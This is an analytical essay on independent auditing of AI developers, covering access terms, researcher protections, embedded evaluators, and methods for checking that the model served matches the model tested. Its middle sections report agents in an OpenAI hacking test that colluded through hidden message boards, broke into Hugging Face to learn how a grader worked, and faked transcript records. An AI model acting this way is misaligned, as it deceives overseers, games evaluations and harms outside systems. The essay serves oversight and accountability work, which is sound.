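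The new results don't cover the most powerful methods Casper and colleagues had in mind, because the probing didn't involve fine-tuning the audited model, using its gradients or reading its training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not. The small gains from deeper layers are therefore not a good reason for a company to refuse access to the weights.

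Small probes are also a poor substitute for a team of experts. A better method might find more with the same access, so the scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum. But the charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes each combination look somewhat better than an auditor could expect from a single attempt. Two of the three audits used tiny models with five inputs each. "Computing power" meant only the size of the probe, so the results are weak evidence of how much an evaluator needs to run a large model through weeks of difficult tasks.

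Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes replace one another, so a company that won't share a model's internals might offer more queries instead. Charnock and colleagues say that the different aspects of access don't appear to be substitutable, but that one can partly offset another. For example, word probabilities can save time by reducing the number of samples an evaluator needs. Their conclusions conflict less than the wording suggests, because a trade that works for a fairness audit can be useless for detecting substituted answers.

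Who proposes the trade between queries and internal access matters, because a company would probably rather provide a million free queries than one internal layer, and the offer would look generous. To work out a fair exchange, someone has to test every level of access on a model with known faults. For a closed model, that tester is usually the company. An auditor could use a published model as a guide, but the benefit of access varies between models. Goyal and colleagues found that full access improved lie detection by 0.21 on Mistral and only 0.08 on Gemma. Someone other than the company should decide which combination of resources the audit needs, starting from the audit's purpose.

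Better access also can't make a test realistic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it is very hard to ensure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results become less certain as evaluators move from testing single models to testing groups of AI agents working together.

### Testing without permission

Researchers can also test a product through ordinary accounts. They get only black-box access with the filters on, and only after release, but the company doesn't choose them and can't stop them by withholding an invitation.

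A developer can, however, close researchers' accounts. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, summarises a review of seven leading developers' policies. Their terms of service generally prohibited the testing that safety research requires. Researchers were not allowed, for example, to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to national security. Anyone who did so risked a ban or legal action, and companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws.

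Companies have reason to set such terms, because a researcher's first attempt to extract instructions for a weapon looks much like a criminal's. But they value the same work when they commission it. In September 2026, OpenAI cited internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor. Under terms like those in the review, a researcher who checked that claim uninvited would risk losing her account.

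The brief proposes a safe harbour, a commitment to protect researchers who test AI systems in good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one. Conventional software offers a precedent. Many companies promise not to pursue people who look for security flaws responsibly, there are established customs for reporting flaws, and the US Department of Justice has adopted protections for these researchers.

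A company could keep a promise not to sue a researcher and still close their account. A useful safe harbour would therefore also need to cover suspensions and let researchers appeal to someone outside the company. Otherwise the company would decide what counts as good faith, and it might judge researchers more harshly when their findings embarrass it.

Voluntary promises have had mixed results. In July 2023, many leading companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. By February 2025, according to the Stanford brief, some were paying for reports of security flaws, but none of the seven in the review offered comprehensive protection for safety research. Some may have improved their terms since. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but a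 company can keep that pledge without protecting anyone it didn't invite.

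## Evaluators inside AI companies: scope, staff interviews and publication

A researcher with an ordinary account can test the models a company sells, but she can't see what unreleased models do on the company's computers. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a hacking test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could trace what the agents did to its systems, but most of the evidence about why was in OpenAI's records, which outsiders could read only by invitation.

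OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate its agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI first offered two days in its offices at the end of July, then invited the team back twice in August, for six days in total. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to an OpenAI model for its analysis. According to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times story in The Indian Express, the researchers could study the agents' logs only in the building. Cotra said they stayed until ten each night.

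The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI added the last question and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out the agents' behaviour in training since May, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

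### What the investigation established

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

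Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts (the records of their reasoning and actions) and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

Some agents also practised faking their transcripts. METR found false records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though these were all small, obvious trials. The system under investigation could alter a record without the company's knowledge, whereas auditors usually worry about the company's staff doing so.

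For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they noted that this collection was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, including some from the earlier set. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

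This is a good test for missing evidence, because an agent missing from the transcripts would still appear on the board. But OpenAI supplied both sets of records, and METR could not entirely rule out that agents had edited the board before OpenAI copied it. The report would have been much weaker if OpenAI had not allowed visits beyond the original two days. Cotra told the Times that the team learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

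METR could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution, but it stopped METR from rerunning the events with different instructions to see what had prompted the attack. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR believes a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. METR got nearly complete transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

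Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Sol is an OpenAI model, and it supplied the other 5% or so of the attackers. It often adopted the attacking agents' version of events. In one case it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR found no specific lie in Sol's work but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Since the logs could not leave OpenAI's offices, the researchers would presumably have struggled to use a rival company's model.

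Even with these limits, the report is strong evidence of how the attack happened, but much weaker evidence of how often OpenAI's agents misbehave or whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the Times that the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging the severity of the incident and the repairs. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet, and METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't allow METR to look for a pattern.

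### From pledge to contract

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow its rival Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. He called it "employee-like access". An evaluator who works inside a company with this kind of access is usually called an embedded evaluator.

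Six days later, an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set out what that should mean. It asks companies to give evaluators the same access as their own senior staff doing comparable work, including the same systems, data, tools and offices, and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant employees. Companies may exclude data belonging to customers and other third parties. Several signatories lead or work for organisations that would do the evaluating, including Transluce and METR, so they have an interest in generous terms. Still, their definition is a fair reading of Altman's words.

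In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic had said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Anthropic has also granted METR employee-level access, according to the Reuters report that described its arrangement with SecureBio. On access, at least, this is closer to the Forum's letter than anything OpenAI has signed.

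OpenAI had already tried an embedded review from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. The reviewers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the patches.

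On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of all four and Apollo Research's account of its own terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes its terms in more detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study a reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.

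| Assessor | Task | Systems and records | Duration and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of monitoring and flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A first phase; a broader review of monitoring depends on agreeing its scope |
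| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one internal model; chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December; public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal activity of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

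The four tasks are useful, and METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. But each assessor sees only the part of OpenAI that its task requires, and, as thezvi points out, none of the tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. An ordinary employee can also learn about things outside her own work. She might see a worrying message about another team's model and ask someone about it over lunch.

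Under Transluce's agreement for an embedded assessment, OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Screening on these grounds is reasonable, but it also gives OpenAI some say over who does the audit. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, and OpenAI provides the compute, devices and workspace.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can also approach the Committee directly, and the Committee will receive the unredacted report. This partly meets the Forum's condition that evaluators have prompt and unfiltered contact with the board. The Committee is still part of OpenAI's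 governance, so the arrangement helps most if its members are willing to overrule the executives.

Critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. In the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired the month before, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

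OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It plans another assessment with Transluce in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, with broader access. OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement whose terms fall far short of what Altman had promised.

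The critics are right about the present terms, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or is moving towards it slowly. The 2027 assessment should provide better evidence on that than either side's current statements.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

An evaluator can ask for a document only if she has some idea that it exists, but employees can tell her about problems she hadn't thought to look for. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx told NPR. A year earlier, OpenAI had said that it used outside assessors partly to protect against blind spots.

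In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the transcripts covered little more than a week, but several OpenAI researchers told the team that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This changed how the July incident could be understood. METR could include the remark in its report, and OpenAI had also described such boards in a public talk.

Apollo has to follow stricter rules. OpenAI keeps a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's team. If someone who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

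Under a second rule, Apollo may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring logs, and would not need OpenAI's confirmation if it found one. If the logs were outside the agreed access, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that it had been unable to get confirmation about the monitor, but not what the engineer had said.

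Requiring some kind of proof is sensible, because the engineer might have misremembered the weekend or misunderstood a routine test. A company's accountants wouldn't rely on a remark in a corridor either, but they can check a client's cash by writing to the bank. Apollo has to ask OpenAI, the company it is assessing, and OpenAI has more reason to confirm a flattering story than an embarrassing one.

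Selective confirmation could bias a report considerably. Suppose employees tell Apollo ten true things, five favorable to OpenAI and five unfavorable. OpenAI confirms all the favorable ones and one unfavorable one, and Apollo proves two more of the unfavorable ones itself. The report will then contain five favorable facts and three unfavorable ones, plus a note that OpenAI twice declined to confirm something. Wider access to logs would reduce this bias by letting Apollo prove more itself.

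A request for confirmation also lets OpenAI know that someone has talked. If only a few approved employees know about the monitor, OpenAI may be able to guess who it was. An employee might reasonably consider that risk before saying anything.

### Three dismissals

Employees had a recent reason to be careful. In early October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

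OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, in The Financial Express, reports that OpenAI's research leaders said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in public. The leaders denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said many OpenAI researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier statement, taken from the Wall Street Journal, that the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures".

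The researchers give a different account. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three said in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

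Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is normal, but it means the only detailed account comes from the people it fired. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

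The dismissals may make staff less willing to talk under either account. If Korbak's is correct, an employee whose job was to help the auditors lost that job without learning what he had said wrong. If OpenAI's is correct, its remaining staff know that colleagues went beyond what was allowed but may not know what the limits were. OpenAI could help by publishing what employees may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules. The Forum's letter asks companies to protect evaluators against retaliation, but it doesn't ask for similar protection for the employees who talk to them.

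### Who has the last word on a report

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies were privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

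Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish. For firms new to the work, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learn how its models operate. Faculty may well be one of these firms. A right of approval is much stronger than a right to remove trade secrets, because it lets the company delay a report over its wording or conclusions.

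OpenAI said that it does not seek to approve whole reports, that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. In the summer review of its monitoring system, however, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

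The companies have a serious case for some control, because an embedded evaluator sees more trade secrets and unfixed flaws than one who tests a model from outside. Reuters reported that two measures to prevent leaks were under discussion: having company staff watch the embedded teams work, and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But employees would find it hard to speak candidly in front of an observer, and the ban would strain a field that already has too few experts.

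How much a redaction matters depends on what it removes. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI allowed the researchers to quote no more than 30 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Readers lost some detail but could still follow the argument. OpenAI also removed some information about how the main model had been trained and used, which is a greater loss to anyone trying to work out why the model behaved as it did.

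METR could say whether the redactions mattered, and its report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This statement is valuable because the researchers had seen the full version, but readers have to trust their judgement. The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings, but wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions. It was honest of them to disclose this, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

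Apollo's November terms improve on those of the summer review. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce keeps editorial control and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

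Transluce has also accepted a much broader restriction, which bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that rule, the Hugging Face investigators could have told the public almost nothing about the model behind 95% of the attacking agents. The Safety and Security Committee would still learn of such findings, but customers, other companies and most governments would not.

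The Forum's letter would limit redactions to critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and would set a time limit on the process. The company could still claim that a paragraph falls into one of those categories. *Question mark over AI giants’ audits*, an opinion article in The Financial Express, suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide on redactions whenever publication might cause harm. The public version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any material disagreement. This seems sensible, so long as the company doesn't choose the reviewer. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told the Times that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property.

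### Publishing what the company refused

Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the terms of outside evaluations. According to the Forum's letter, early users include METR and SecureBio. If evaluators describe their conditions in the same way, readers can compare companies' terms.

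A list of what evaluators were refused access to lets readers work out the range in which the full result must lie, as an aid monitor can by counting the sites closed to her. If OpenAI showed Transluce 30 of its 40 tests for deception and six of those were badly designed, readers who knew about the ten refusals could calculate that between 15% and 40% of all the tests were badly designed.

As with districts that turn away aid monitors, a company's refusal means more when it has also rejected the evaluator's offer to work around its stated objection, for example by reading a document on the company's own device. A useful list of refusals would therefore include the company's reasons and any alternatives the evaluator proposed.

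Even so, the list leaves out anything the evaluator never asked for. She may not know that a record exists, or she may expect a refusal and decide not to risk goodwill by asking. Much of the bargaining also happens before anyone signs a contract. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access and scope. If evaluators list only the requests they make after work begins, a company can keep the list short by agreeing only to a narrow scope at the start. Publishing METR's broader original proposal beside its final agreement with OpenAI, for example, would show readers what the agreement left out.

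OpenAI might also ask Transluce to redact the name of a system that OpenAI refused to show it. The list will appear only with the final report, which may be too late to affect a model's release.

The right to describe gaps may work best before publication, while the company can still fill them. The second draft of the Hugging Face report noted that the transcripts were incomplete. OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them a fuller set. It might have done so anyway, since METR describes OpenAI's staff as forthcoming throughout. But OpenAI knew that the published report would probably mention the missing transcripts if it did nothing.

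## Checking that the system tested is the system in use

An evaluator with full access to a model learns about the copy she tests, but customers may be using a different one. The company might have updated the model after she left or installed the wrong version by mistake, and she could not tell from her test results. This problem arises whenever an auditor examines something in one place and the public uses it in another. Britain spent years trying to solve it for telephone equipment.

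### Huawei's source code and Britain's networks

In November 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the security of the equipment it sold to British phone companies. Huawei owned and funded the centre. From 2014 a board oversaw its work. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair.

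Huawei's ownership doesn't seem to have made the centre lenient. The NCSC had the final say over which products the centre examined, and the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), the accountants Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence in 2018 and found no major concerns. Huawei had approved the building to hold all its source code. The centre completed 39 product evaluations that year and found enough serious faults that the board could offer "only limited assurance" about the risks to national security.

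The centre had more trouble with authenticity. Its engineers read source code, the text that programmers write, but phone networks run binaries, the machine-readable files built from it. The centre therefore had to build a binary from the source code it held and check that it matched the one installed in the network. The board reported that the centre could not do this reliably. Build tools often insert details such as the date or a folder name, so the same source code can produce a slightly different file each time. An inspector who finds a difference then has to work out whether it is a harmless detail of this kind or a back door.

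The NCSC wanted every Huawei product in Britain to have "repeatable builds", which would let the centre make this comparison routinely, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed the underlying faults on Huawei's software engineering, and in 2019 it reported no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. Its *Annual Report 2021* recorded progress in 2020 on matching binaries, ten years after the centre opened. Until the centre could match the files, its findings applied to the phone networks only if Huawei had built the installed software from the code it handed over.

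### What can change after an AI test

After a test, an AI company can change the model's weights, rewrite its hidden instructions, or loosen or tighten its filters. It can also compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly alters its answers.

Some of these changes are accidents. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) describes three occasions in 2025 when users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered hidden instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) points out that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse the same year and went unnoticed for weeks, even though at their peak they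 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator who had tested the model a month earlier would have had no way of knowing that its answers had since become worse.

A company may also have a motive to switch versions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a tension between a model's usefulness to customers and its performance in an audit. A cautious version might pass the audit, while a more obliging one might sell better. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would help prevent accidental mix-ups, but a company could still deliberately put the same identifier on two models.

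### Looking for a swap from outside

Most research on detecting model swaps concerns resellers and hosting services, which can save money by supplying a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 models offered by three of these resellers. Eleven failed an identity check, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A failed check suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, and a reseller that passes can change models the next day.

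*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to catch a provider that swaps models. It focuses on quantized copies, which are among the hardest substitutes to detect.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a program to recognise each model's style | About 98% accurate between different models in earlier work, but about 50%, the same as guessing, between a model and its quantized copy |
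| Ask the model what it is | It usually names its family and developer, but gets details such as its size right less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction can make it give another name |
| Compare scores on standard exams | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge exam and its quantized copy 77.8% |
| Compare random samples of answers | Caught quantized copies of smaller models less than a fifth of the time |
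| Compare word probabilities | Much more sensitive, but requires a reference copy of the model and a provider willing to disclose the probabilities |

Later methods are cheaper and better at detecting a complete swap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that identifies models by how often they give each answer to a question. For example, when asked for a random number, one model may choose 7 much more often than another does. The researchers asked a service five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each, and compared the mix of answers with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted source. They tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models they studied in most detail, the method was right more than 99.5% of the time, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit.

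A partial swap is much harder to detect than a full one. Suppose the advertised model picks 7 in 60% of tries and the substitute picks it in 40%. In 50 tries, the auditor expects 30 sevens from the advertised model and 20 from the substitute. Chance typically shifts the count by about 3.5, so a gap of ten stands out. If the provider sends only one request in ten to the substitute, the expected count falls from 30 to 29, which she couldn't distinguish from chance. She would need about 5,000 tries, a hundred times as many, to see the difference as clearly, because the gap in rates is ten times smaller and random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

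These tests can also flag an honest provider that has changed only a setting. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged 78% of swaps and only 8% of small changes to temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. But it also flagged 61% of large changes in how much the model reasoned before answering. A customer checking whether a reseller is cheating would consider these false alarms, but a safety evaluator might want to know about them, because a model that reasons for longer may be able to do more harm.

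An auditor can also watch a service for changes over time. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 likely changes. Monitoring one service this way would cost about 14 cents a year at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two declined to share details and two didn't reply. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, disclosed the necessary probabilities. The method in the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. It uses questions for which two answers are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model can change which one it gives. The researchers tried it on 131 services.

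All these methods compare a service with something the auditor already trusts. To check a reseller, she can use the developer's official service as the reference. When the developer is the audited party, she has to collect the reference herself. For example, she could ask Miao and colleagues' five questions during the evaluation and again through an ordinary account after the launch. This would take little effort and would probably catch a careless swap, as long as the company used the same hidden instructions and settings both times. If someone outside the company held a reference copy of the model, the auditor could make the comparison at any time.

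A determined company could still get around the test. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider might recognise audit questions and send them to the genuine model while giving everyone else a cheaper one. A question that arrives 50 times in a row is easy to recognise. The auditor can vary her wording and spread her questions over several accounts, but the company knows more about its traffic than she does. In Goyal, Cen and Ho's substitution experiment, an auditor who saw only a model's predictions did no better than guessing, which also suggests that outside testing has limits.

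### Matching fingerprints

A more reliable approach is to have the machine report which model it is running. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed such a system and built a small working version.

It relies on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The string works as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Publishing the string doesn't reveal the weights. In slightly simplified form, an audit would go like this:

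1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of the weights, say 7c1e. (A real one would be much longer.) The auditor publishes fingerprints of her test questions and of the program that marks the answers.
2. A server starts an enclave, a protected area of the processor whose contents the server's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which program the enclave is running, using a secret key that nobody can extract. This is hardware attestation. The developer and the auditor both check the signature and confirm that the program is the one they agreed on.
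3. The developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in her test, both encrypted. Only the enclave can decrypt them, so the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions.
4. The enclave calculates the fingerprint of the weights it has received and runs the test. It then issues a signed report that links 7c1e and the fingerprints of the test to the score, and the report goes into a public log.
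5. After the launch, the company also runs the model for customers inside an enclave, which refuses to start unless the weights match the log. Every answer comes with a signed report that includes the model's fingerprint.
6. The auditor, or any customer, compares that fingerprint with the one in the log. If they differ, or if an answer has no report, she has no assurance that it came from the model that passed the test.

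The chip's role is much like the bank's in a confirmation, because the auditor can get an answer from it without going through the client. The system also protects the auditor's questions, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators' secrets matter as much as developers'.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the system on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion weights. They had to quantize it heavily to fit it into the enclave.

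| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics chip without enclave, model not quantized | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip, the type of processor that normally runs AI models. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the graphics chip with the ordinary processor without an enclave.) Most of the difference comes from using a slow processor. Some newer graphics chips also have protected areas, and Cai and colleagues tested one with a similar small model. The protection reduced output by about 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service operates.

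Overhead that low would be a weak excuse for refusing hardware attestation, at least for small models. The largest models run on many chips at once, and neither team measured the overhead of protecting a whole group of chips.

Quantization also brings back part of the original problem, because the copy tested differs from the model in use. The copy in the enclave scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge exam and the full model scored 58.9%, although some of the gap may be because the two set-ups could handle different amounts of text. Schnabl and colleagues' design lets a company prove that the quantized copy came from the full model, test the copy and then release the full model. Testing the copy may be acceptable when the test is for politeness, but if the test is for whether a model can help someone make a weapon, a low score from the weaker copy could be falsely reassuring.

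### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that an answer came from weights with a particular fingerprint, without revealing the weights or relying on a special chip. The company writes out each step of the calculation behind the answer as a large set of equations. It then produces a short proof that lets a checker test random combinations of the equations. A false step anywhere would almost certainly make the check fail. The proof also hides the numbers, so the checker learns only that the calculation was correct.

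The main drawback is speed. According to Chauvin and colleagues, who cite a 2024 system called zkLLM, each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights and is about 200 kilobytes long. Leading companies don't publish their models' sizes, but most are probably much larger. No service could make customers wait that long for every reply. TOPLOC, a 2025 system that needs less computation, checks a compact record of the model's internal activity instead, but the checker must be able to run the model.

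Spot checks might make zero-knowledge proofs practical. Suppose a company records a fingerprint of every question and answer as it serves them, and an auditor later picks 300 at random and demands proofs. If the company used a different model for 1% of its answers, the chance that the sample would miss all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At five minutes each, the proofs would take 25 hours of computing. The company must record the answers before it knows which ones the auditor will pick, and the auditor needs some way to confirm that the record is complete, perhaps by checking it against answers that customers have kept.

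A proof also has to reproduce the model's arithmetic exactly, and ordinary AI services aren't that consistent. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to two models, with settings meant to remove all randomness, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from copies the researchers ran themselves. A company would probably have to change how it runs its model before an auditor could spot-check it with proofs. For now, hardware attestation looks like the more practical choice for large models, provided people trust the chip.

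### Where a match proves too little

A fingerprint of the weights can't show whether other parts of the system have changed. In the Grok incidents, the problem was in the hidden instructions, so the fingerprint could have matched throughout. A company could also fingerprint the instructions, filters, tools and settings without revealing their contents. But it may adjust its filters every week for good reasons, and each adjustment would produce a new fingerprint that didn't match the one taken during the test.

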